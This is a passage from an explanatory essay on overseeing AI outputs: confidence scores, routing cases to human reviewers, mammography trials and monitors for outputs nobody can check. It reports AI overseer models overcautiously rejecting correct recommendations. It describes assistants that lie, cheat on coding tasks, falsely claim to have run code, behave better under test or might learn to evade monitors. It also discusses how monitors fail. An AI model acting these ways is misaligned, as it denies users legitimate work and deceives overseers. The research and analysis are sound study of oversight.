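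In the second study in Cau and Spano's *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people screened job candidates and could ask for an explanation. CG3HCI's *Paper Accepted at IUI 2025* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own group, reports that the four types of explanation did not differ significantly in their effect on accuracy or over-reliance. People who asked for help were less confident in their decisions.

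Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, then combined data from 146 people in the loan study and 96 in the job study. They compared explanations of the individual prediction with more general descriptions of the model, using only decisions where the AI was right. Their estimates imply the following accuracy:

| AI's confidence | General description | Explanation of this prediction |
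|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

Confidence seems to matter more than the type of explanation here, but the table compares cases where the AI's confidence was high with cases where it was low, and the high-confidence cases may have been easier. It does not compare showing confidence with hiding it. Also, when the AI is right, people are accurate if they agree with it, so a display that led them to accept every output would look perfect on those cases.

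The researchers studied over-reliance using only 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Explanations of the individual prediction seemed to reduce over-reliance among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking and increase it among those who do. The evidence for this is weak, and the full loan study found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### The average over 106 experiments

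*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (standardised effect 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (−0.23). Berger and colleagues later re-examined the 74 studies in this meta-analysis.

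Vaccaro and colleagues then checked whether that second figure depended on what people saw and on who was better at the task:

| Experiments | Results | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without explanations | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| With AI confidence | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
| Without AI confidence | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |
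| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |

Neither explanations nor confidence made a significant difference. The estimates favour confidence, but the intervals overlap widely, and the researchers had not registered confidence as a factor in advance. Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered far more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and confidence and more on how people and AI divide the work.

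The first four rows do not directly compare explanations with confidence. An experiment that showed both explanations and confidence counts toward the first and third rows, and the experiments in each row also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. A display could therefore help on some tasks even if these averages show no benefit.

### The missing comparison

| Study | People | Comparison | Effect on accuracy | Other differences |
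|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 per group | Prediction alone, with confidence or with an explanation | None significant | Confidence changed when people followed the AI |
| Bansal and colleagues | About 100 per group | Confidence, with or without explanations | None significant | People found some explanations more useful |
| Papantonis and Belle | 112 | Prediction, then confidence, track record and explanations added in turn | No gain beyond confidence | Explanations improved understanding of the model |
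| Silva and colleagues | 286 | Probabilities, invented expert votes, five kinds of explanation or nothing | None significant | People rated counterfactuals above probabilities |
| Cau and Spano, loans | 288 | No AI, or confidence with or without four kinds of explanation | None in the planned test | People found counterfactuals harder to understand |
| Cau and Spano, job candidates | 96 in the re-analysis | Four kinds of explanation on request | None significant | People who asked for help were less confident |

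Neither these studies nor the experiments on conformal sets described earlier tested a neighbour score, a conformal set or a monitor's flag against an explanation. Jain and colleagues' experiments at Google DeepMind varied what human raters saw, but they too used the AI's own confidence to choose which cases people should judge.

Chen and colleagues' small study comes closest to this comparison. Participants saw similar past cases with the AI's prediction and the right answer for each, which is the information used to calculate a neighbour score. But they had to work out for themselves how often the AI had failed on those cases, and they could also learn from the details of each one. Showing people only a score may therefore not reduce over-reliance the way showing them the cases did.

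The results for confidence may not carry over to outside scores either. On the beer reviews, seven of the eight errors fell in the lower half of confidence scores, so a second signal could add little. An outside score would help more where the model's confidence predicts errors poorly.

A direct test would randomly assign people to see the AI's answer alone, with an explanation, with an outside score, or with both. It would report their decisions separately for right and wrong answers. If accuracy varied between people as much as it did on the beer reviews, about 120 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference. That is only slightly more people per group than Bansal and colleagues had in 2021.

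## Should the score be shown to the reviewer, or decide which cases get reviewed?

An organisation can use a score without showing it to anyone, by accepting the AI's high-scoring answers automatically and sending the rest to people. This is called routing. Reviewers then don't have to decide how much weight to give a score of 70%, which many people in the earlier experiments did badly. However, nobody checks the answers above the threshold, so the choice of threshold matters a lot.

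### Setting the threshold

The rule is to accept the AI's answer if its score is above a threshold *T*, and otherwise to let a person decide. To choose *T*, a developer needs past cases with known answers that both the AI and people have judged. She counts how many final answers would have been right at each possible threshold and picks the threshold with the highest count.

Reviews also take time, so the threshold that gives the most accurate results may not be the best one. If a wrong answer takes 20 minutes to correct and a review takes two, a review is worth the time only where the person is at least ten percentage points more likely to be right than the AI. Other organisations start from the number of reviews they can carry out. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, lists how earlier studies chose their thresholds. In one simulation, researchers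 chose a score in advance that would leave about half of the mammograms unread. Another team took its threshold from a separate set of mammograms.

A single threshold works well only if people do better than the AI on all the low-scoring cases. "Learning to defer" drops that assumption by also estimating how accurate the person is at each score. Here is an invented example with 100 cases:

| AI's score | Cases | AI right | Person right |
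|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| 60% to 80% | 30 | 21 | 25 |
| Above 80% | 50 | 48 | 40 |

The AI alone gets 80 right. Handing the person every case scored up to 80% raises the total to 83 and takes 50 reviews. Handing over only the cases below 60% gives 79, one fewer than the AI alone, because those cases (blurred scans, perhaps) are as hard for the person as for the AI. The best choice is to hand over only the cases from 60% to 80%, which gives 84 right answers with 30 reviews but requires two thresholds instead of one.

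### An AI fact-checker with people behind it

The Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, discussed earlier, is the most detailed test of routing on language model outputs. Its 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers trained another Gemini model to check each sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict.

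The checker judged every sentence 50 times. After the researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, an average of about 33 remained per sentence. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of attempts that agreed with it became the score, which could range from 0.5 to 1.

This is an outside score for the model that wrote the sentence, because a separate model, the checker, produced it. But it is also the checker's confidence in its own verdict. If a misleading web page leads the checker to the same wrong verdict every time, that verdict gets a score of 1. The writer and the checker are both Gemini models, so they may also make some of the same factual errors.

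The researchers took the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer. By that standard, individual participants recruited online were right 75.1% of the time. (The 80.6% given earlier for their majority vote appears as 84.7% in an appendix, which is still below the AI's 87.7%.) The threshold was 0.62, and the earlier result breaks down as follows, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

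| AI's score | Sentences | AI right | People's majority vote right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | | AI |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | People |

Routing therefore gets 1,513 + 200 = 1,713 sentences right, or 89.3%, compared with 1,682 for the AI alone. Sentences had an average of 5.5 human ratings each, so the 280 sentences took about 1,540 ratings, or about 50 for each of the 31 additional right answers.

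The gain may also be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 after seeing which thresholds worked best on the same sentences. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62. A later round with new human ratings reached 90.3% at the same threshold, but it reused the same sentences and AI scores, so nobody has yet shown that 0.62 would work as well on new sentences.

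The study also lets us compare routing with having people decide every case with the AI's help. In the later round, people rated all 1,918 sentences with and without assistance. Assistance made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. Routing was more accurate than the AI alone, and people had to rate only 15% of the sentences.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing an AI's probabilities. From an economic analysis of their data, they similarly concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's evidence with their own correctly, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction also saves little labour, because they still have to read every scan.

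### What to show people on the cases they get

Even with routing, someone has to decide what reviewers see on the cases they receive. Jain and colleagues tested nine displays against no help, with an average of 72 people in each of the ten groups. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-scoring sentences for three of the groups.

| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
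|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and was not itself published. Reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, as written reasons did in the melanoma experiment. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right, without doing harm when it was wrong. A checker that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found the right web page, and a person who reads the quotation without the verdict can draw a better conclusion.

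The harm from verdicts with reasoning is well established, but the benefit of quotations is less so. Quotations produced the only significant improvement among the nine displays (*p* = 0.023). If none of the displays had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value that low would still be almost one in five.

Adding the score didn't help either. People who saw the AI's verdict and confidence score, but no quotations or reasoning, were significantly less accurate than unaided people when the AI was wrong. All 280 sentences had scores between 0.5 and 0.62, so the scores could hardly help anyone decide which verdicts to doubt.

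Two other results differ from earlier experiments. Showing people one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't led to the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, though this was not significantly different from giving no help. Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments had seemed more promising. In the fact-checking study, the two-sided display had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides. A bonus for accuracy also did not reduce over-reliance, although higher pay had reduced it in the maze experiments. Extra effort may be less reliable for finding a flaw in a plausible argument than in a maze.

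Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. These raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole arrangement to 91.3%. But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the two-point gain over unaided people probably came from practice.

The last round supports that suspicion. By then, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the low-scoring sentences, up from 67.3%. All the groups in this round drew on the same practised pool:

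| What people saw | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 90.5% |
| Everything, including reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the low-scoring sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The safest design for practised reviewers in this study was therefore to use the score to choose the cases and hide the AI's verdict.

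### Allowing for the clinician's accuracy

CoDoC, a medical imaging system from Google and DeepMind, uses learning to defer. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023.

CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. From these it estimates how accurate the clinician and the AI are at each score, and a setting controls how it weighs missed disease against false alarms. It then refers a case to the clinician if the score falls in the range where the clinician does better. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores because a hospital may have only a few dozen confirmed cancers to learn from, and with so few, many different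 thresholds would look equally good. With plenty of past cases, an ordinary search for the best thresholds worked about as well.

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. On records from 25,856 women, letting the AI decide some cases and sending the rest to the usual readers would have found as many cancers and recalled fewer women for further tests, 41 per 1,000 instead of 48. Human readings per case would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7.

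The gain looked larger at an American hospital, where recalls would have fallen from 159 to 88 per 1,000. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so detecting one or two more or fewer would have changed the detection rate noticeably.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, all of which were better than the radiologists. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the systems but did not help the two strongest. That failure is the most useful result for someone deciding whether to adopt routing.

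To find out why, the researchers gave the method an unfair advantage by letting it choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to hand over and fitting them on the same cases used for testing. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. The problem was that the radiologists weren't enough better than the AI at any score for a handover to help, not that the threshold was badly chosen. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a system.

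All of these results come from simulations using past records. The radiologists gave their opinions in ordinary practice, without knowing that an AI had classed the case as difficult. If they knew, they might read more carefully, or they might assume something was wrong and recall too many patients.

### Breast-screening trials

Screening programmes have since tested AI allocation on women attending for mammograms. The largest completed trial is Sweden's MASAI, with 105,934 women. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, in one half of the trial an AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard.

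The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that could be due to chance, but the trial set out to show only that screening with AI was not worse. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

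MASAI is good evidence for routing and marking combined, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from routing. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. At least one person read every mammogram, and the score decided only how many people did. One of the trial's researchers told ecancer that screening still needs at least one radiologist.

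AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women that went further. The researchers, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, excluded about two-thirds of the mammograms from human reading because the AI rated them low-risk. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had set as acceptable. The extra cancers and recalls must have come from the third of mammograms that people still read.

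How many cancers go unread depends on the threshold. A 2019 study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, used a similar scale of 1 to 10. Leaving mammograms with scores up to 5 unread would have cut reading by 47%, but it would have excluded 7% of the mammograms on which radiologists had correctly spotted cancer. A limit of 2 would have cut reading by 17% and excluded 1% of those mammograms. A quarter of the mammograms in the study showed cancer, so the savings don't carry over directly to screening, where the share is well under 1%.

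Newer systems seem to offer a better trade-off between workload and missed cancers. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations. Having radiologists read only the high-risk examinations could have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

A score can change how closely people look even if they still read everything. In German screening, an AI labelled 56.7% of examinations as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. The labelled examinations may have been easier, which would explain some of the difference, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times without AI. The quick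 readings contributed little, judging by the researchers' calculation of the results if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower.

A threshold that works on past mammograms may not work in a clinic. Researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past cases from Britain's National Health Service, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that live scores were distributed differently from past ones, so the threshold had to change. Without that trial run, the sites could have sent radiologists too many or too few cases. England began a much larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according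 to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Routing can also send a case to a better test instead of another reader. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI selected women whose mammograms looked normal but whose cancer risk it rated as high. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an additional MRI. The MRI provided new evidence, whereas a second radiologist would have looked at the same mammogram and might have missed the same signs.

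### When people choose which AI to trust

In all these systems, a fixed rule determines when a person gets involved, but people can also make that choice themselves. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using a trivia tournament where 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents.

In one part of the game, an AI agent on the team could answer by itself, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Players could not check its answer first, but they could mute the agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. The researchers estimate that these teams gained 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have gained. But only 9% of the mutings came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the agent had lost points. Another drawback of muting is that it silences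 the agent on easy and hard questions alike.

In the other part, teams gave their own answer, then saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then decided. This worked very well:

| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
| Team before seeing the AIs' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
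| Team after seeing the AIs' answers | 81.7% |

Showing people the AI's answers worked better here than any rule for choosing between the two AIs could have. Routing cases by confidence would have failed because, when the team and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence barely indicated who was right. The agents came from different builders, so 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

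The results probably differ from those of the fact-checking study because the tasks differ. Trivia experts who can't recall an answer often recognise it when they see it, and the organisers had chosen questions on which people and AIs had different strengths. Someone who reads the verdict "accurate" can't recognise it as right in the same way. Routing therefore seems better when people can't easily recognise a right answer and the score is good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Assistance seems better when the reverse is true.

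Even the experts, when their first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Routing a case to a person without showing any AI answers avoids this false confirmation.

### Confident errors that nobody sees

Routing sends low-scoring outputs to human reviewers, but wrong answers can also score high. The AI in the fact-checking study made 236 errors. Only 111 were among the 280 sentences that people reviewed. The other 125 were among the 1,638 sentences that the system accepted without review.

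This limits what better reviewers can achieve. If people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been 93.5%. Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% with quotations, and about three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences nobody had reviewed. Raising the threshold would send more of those errors to a person, but the AI is right on most of the added sentences, and there the person is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. A second score that doesn't depend on the checker's confidence, such as how often the checker failed on similar sentences, would help more if it picked out some of the 125 errors in unreviewed sentences.

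To estimate how many errors are getting through, an organisation can send a random sample of accepted answers to reviewers without telling them that the score was high. A sample of 100 accepted sentences from this study would contain about eight errors, enough for a rough estimate. Rare errors are much harder to measure. If one in 5,000 unread mammograms showed a cancer that a radiologist would have spotted, a radiologist who read 1,000 of them at random would have an 82% chance of finding none of these cancers. A screening programme has to wait for interval cancers instead, which are diagnosed between screenings, after the delay has already harmed the patients.

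Random checks also keep the threshold up to date. Without them, people judge only the cases routed to them, so the organisation stops learning how they compare with the AI on the rest. It won't notice if the AI gets worse at high-scoring cases or people get better at them.

Reviewers may lose skill as well. The participants in the fact-checking study improved with practice, from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences. Under routing they would have seen only about one sentence in seven, all of them difficult. Similarly, a trainee radiologist who reads only suspicious mammograms gets little practice at recognising a normal one. Mixing in some high-scoring cases gives her that practice and gives the hospital its random check, but it takes up some of the time that routing saves.

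## What changes when the overseer cannot check the answer?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers had answers they could treat as right. They used these answers to count people's mistakes, and developers used similar answers to build trust scores. But people also give AI problems that nobody has solved, and work that is too long for anyone to go through. The overseer then has no right answer to compare the output with when deciding whether to rely on it.

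### Why both routes get harder

An explanation helps most when the overseer can recognise a right answer she could not have found herself. If she can't recognise it, she can only judge whether the reasons sound plausible, and wrong answers can have plausible reasons too.

An overseer can use an outside score without following the AI's reasoning, but somebody must know the answers to past cases. Neighbour scores, conformal sets and probes all depend on those answers. A language model can monitor outputs without them, but then nobody knows how often it is right.

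When people mark outputs that are hard to check, their mistakes become part of the standard for judging monitors. Suppose experts' marks are correct 90% of the time. Monitor A is correct 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, so it agrees with the experts on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of outputs. Monitor B has learned to predict the experts' marks, including their mistakes, so it agrees with them every time but is correct only 90% of the time. An organisation that chose the monitor with the higher agreement would pick B, even though A is correct more often.

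Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, that once a monitor may be better than people, agreement with people can't show that it works, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere. For example, if an AI reports a security hole in a program, someone can try the attack and see whether it succeeds. Some outputs can also be checked against later events, but the answer may come too late for the case in hand.

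### Fitting a score on easier tasks

A developer could instead fit a score on easier tasks, where people can grade the outputs, and then use it on harder ones. Suppose 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong outputs pass the score's threshold, and these rates stay the same on hard tasks.

| Tasks | AI right | Right outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | Share of passed outputs that are right |
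|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 90% | 20% | 98% |
| Hard | 50% | 90% | 20% | 82% |

The score separates right outputs from wrong ones equally well on both kinds of task, but an overseer who expects 2% of the accepted outputs to be wrong will get 18% on the hard tasks. To correct her expectation, she would need to know that the AI is right on only half of the hard tasks, and nobody can check that.

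The two rates may not stay the same either. The probes described earlier did not carry over reliably to tasks that needed different skills. A probe that works by recognising hard questions would be especially unreliable here, because it might give every hard task a low score, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Researchers can study this by fitting a trust score on easy questions and testing it on hard ones whose answers they have held back. This gives useful evidence, but somebody must have been able to answer the hard questions, so researchers must still assume that the results hold for questions nobody can answer.

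The model may also behave better when it suspects a test. The test outputs would then contain few examples of the behaviour that a monitor is meant to catch, and a threshold set on them may be wrong for real use. Newer models may also be harder to monitor than the ones a score was fitted on. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor seem to be weakening in these tests. The report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

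### When another AI reads the explanation

An organisation with too many outputs for people to check may have a second language model check them, often with an account of how the first model reached its answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that a model in this role was harder to persuade than the people in earlier experiments.

In one experiment, five language models received 19 tasks based on Yelp restaurant reviews. In each task, a user named several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and an assistant recommended a restaurant that met either all of them or all but one. When the restaurant failed a requirement, the displayed reviews always included one that revealed the failure. The overseer had to accept or reject the recommendation.

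Chen and colleagues varied the trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken, while keeping the recommendation and the reviews the same. Some overseers' prompts had no trace, some had a four-step summary, and some had a check of each requirement in turn. The fullest version added a claim that the assistant had re-examined one requirement, which was the one the restaurant failed when the recommendation was wrong. The researchers also varied whether each review included the restaurant's name.

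The overseers caught 99.3% of the wrong recommendations without a trace and all of them with the fullest one. In 98% of these catches, they named the requirement that the restaurant really failed. But three of the five models also rejected many more right recommendations when they saw a trace:

| Overseer | Reviews without names: no trace | Fullest trace | Reviews with names: no trace | Fullest trace |
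|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the increases without names were smaller (from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%) and could be due to chance. With names, neither model showed a clear increase.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as the overseer models raising their threshold for approval while still being able to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Their estimates support this, although such estimates are imprecise when nearly every error gets caught. Trace length alone doesn't explain the shift, because the longest trace caused no more wrong rejections than the second longest.

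When the reviews didn't name the restaurants, the overseer complained in about 60% of its wrong rejections that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that complaint. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it. A longer list of claimed checks may give a model more claims to find unproven.

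The extra caution caused more mistakes than it prevented. With unnamed reviews, adding the detailed trace would prevent seven wrong acceptances across 1,000 recommendations, half of them right, but cause 105 more wrong rejections. That is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance is at least 15 times as bad as a wrong rejection. In the worst case, the overseer's stated confidence would not help to find the mistakes. Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

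An organisation can detect such a shift by giving its AI overseer work already known to be good and counting the rejections, but no such work exists for tasks that nobody can check. The experiment also can't show how a trace affects the overseer when an error is hidden, because the overseer always saw the review that exposed the error. A trace in which the AI claims to have checked everything might be much more persuasive when the overseer has no evidence against it.

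### Whether a trace is faithful and whether it is useful

One response to misleading traces is to look for faithful ones, which reflect the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues argue that whether a trace is faithful is a separate question from whether a monitor can use it to detect errors. They give a case study in each direction to show that evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

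Li and colleagues tested whether the stated reasoning of DeepSeek-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, was connected to its computation when it analysed code for security holes. They located a direction in the model's activations associated with identifying a hole and removed the variation along it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen directions. This is weak evidence of a connection, and they don't claim to have shown that the stated reasoning was faithful.

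Li and colleagues then had a jury of three OpenAI models grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They gave the jury the code, the trace, the model's answer and even a reference answer. The jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. They repeated the test with analyses from two larger models. Across all three sets of analyses, people had graded 34 as incorrect, and the jury graded only four of those as incorrect. With stricter instructions, the jury rejected nearly every analysis.

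The jury unanimously accepted a mistaken argument from DeepSeek-14B that two human experts rejected. In the programming language C, a special null character marks the end of a text. DeepSeek-14B argued that null characters inside a text would make a program reserve too little memory, because the function that measures the text stops at the first one. The jury missed that the function that copies the text stops there too, so it never copies more than the program has reserved memory for.

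The problem here was the monitor's competence. A more faithful trace would have contained the same wrong argument, and the jury would presumably have accepted it again. Li and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may well do better, but the jury had a reference answer, which an overseer of unsolved problems would not have.

The second case study points to the opposite conclusion. Li and colleagues added a false hint to exam questions, saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option, and DeepSeek-14B often switched to that option. A monitor that saw the trace and the correct answer correctly classified all 22 test cases as influenced by the hint or not. Seven attempts failed to find a specific place in the network responsible for the switch, so the monitor's success didn't depend on anyone understanding the computation.

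It didn't depend on the trace either. In these 22 cases, the influenced answers were all wrong and the others were all right, so comparing the final answer with the correct one would have worked just as well. A monitor without the correct answer couldn't make that comparison and would have to use the trace. Most of the traces mentioned the expert, but a mention doesn't prove that the hint changed the answer.

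### Checking a written account against the activations

Some researchers combine the two approaches by using an outside score to check an explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) does this for written descriptions of a model's activations. In an existing method, one network describes an activation in words, and a second network rebuilds the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description seems to have captured the activation's content.

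Dingeto found that a description can pass this test even if its details are wrong. Suppose a model reads about a trial in Paris, but the description says the trial was in Rome. Correcting the city may hardly change the rebuilt activation, because most of the match comes from the general topic. In descriptions of activations from Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims clearly affected the match when changed. The true share may be higher, since the test misses some claims that matter.

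Dingeto's remedy is to change the model being described. While it trains, small added predictors read its activations and try to identify chosen facts, such as which of 64 words appeared in the recent text. The training minimises

total loss = error in predicting text + *w* × error in identifying the chosen facts

where *w* sets how much the second part matters. This pushes the model to keep those facts in a form that a simple probe can read. A newly trained probe then checks the written description. If the description mentions a word and the probe finds no sign of it, the claim is probably false.

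Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a probe on a model without the special training. It flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of its flags were right. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who inserted false words chosen to keep the rebuilding score high. The probe's AUROC was still 0.95, while that of the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51, about chance.

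The descriptions remained poor. Fewer than half of the words they mentioned had appeared in the text, so the probe was a better source than the descriptions it was checking. The protection also covered only the chosen words, and on other words the probe did no better than the one on the ordinary model.

This method avoids the shortage of known answers because a computer can look up whether a word appeared in a text, but nobody can look up whether a new scientific theory is true. A correct description also shows only what an activation contains, not whether the model uses it. In Dingeto's tests, altering the stored facts barely changed what the model did. Keeping the facts readable also takes continued effort. In a separate test, the performance of ordinary probes fell almost to chance after 1,500 further training steps, although a correction that required no new labels restored it.

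### Training an observer on questions that have answers

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) deals with the shortage of checkable answers differently, by asking questions about the model instead of about the world. Anyone who can run the model can find out what it does, even when nobody knows whether its answer is right.

The researchers added a second role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same network as the assistant that talks to users, but it answers questions about the assistant and gets its own training. The first stage uses two kinds of question:

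1. **What will the assistant do?** The researchers collect five of the assistant's replies to a prompt, and another model writes a question and answer based on them. The observer sees only the prompt and has to predict the answer.
2. **Why did the assistant reply like that?** The researchers secretly instruct the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The observer sees the reply but not the instruction, and has to work out the trait.

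Neither case requires anyone to know whether the assistant's reply was correct. The observer was then tested on different problems, including whether the assistant had changed its moral judgement to please a user, lied under pressure, cheated on a coding task or falsely claimed to have run some code. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
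| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Separate, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Model trained to describe the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant a follow-up question | 0.776 |

This is encouraging evidence that the observer's training carries over, because it never trained on these tests. Its access to the assistant's activations seems to matter, since two larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But the separate model reading the transcript scored well above both, so the training may have made them worse monitors, which would exaggerate the benefit of access.

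The observer's advantage also depends on how it answers. Its AUROC of 0.907 comes from the probabilities it assigns to two fixed answers. When it reasoned before stating a probability, its AUROC was 0.823, about the same as the 0.822 of a larger outside model that also reasoned.

The researchers tested one model, with its reasoning switched off, and the cheating test had only 40 cases. They did not test the observer on a model trained to hide a goal. Because the two roles share a network, a fault in the assistant could also affect the observer. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

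A perfect observer could reveal that the assistant had cheated or said something it would not normally say. But even an accurate report of the assistant's behaviour would not reveal an honest mistake in a long scientific argument.

### A proof that nobody had to read

In mathematics, an overseer can sometimes be sure of an answer that she could never have checked herself. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines, so reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

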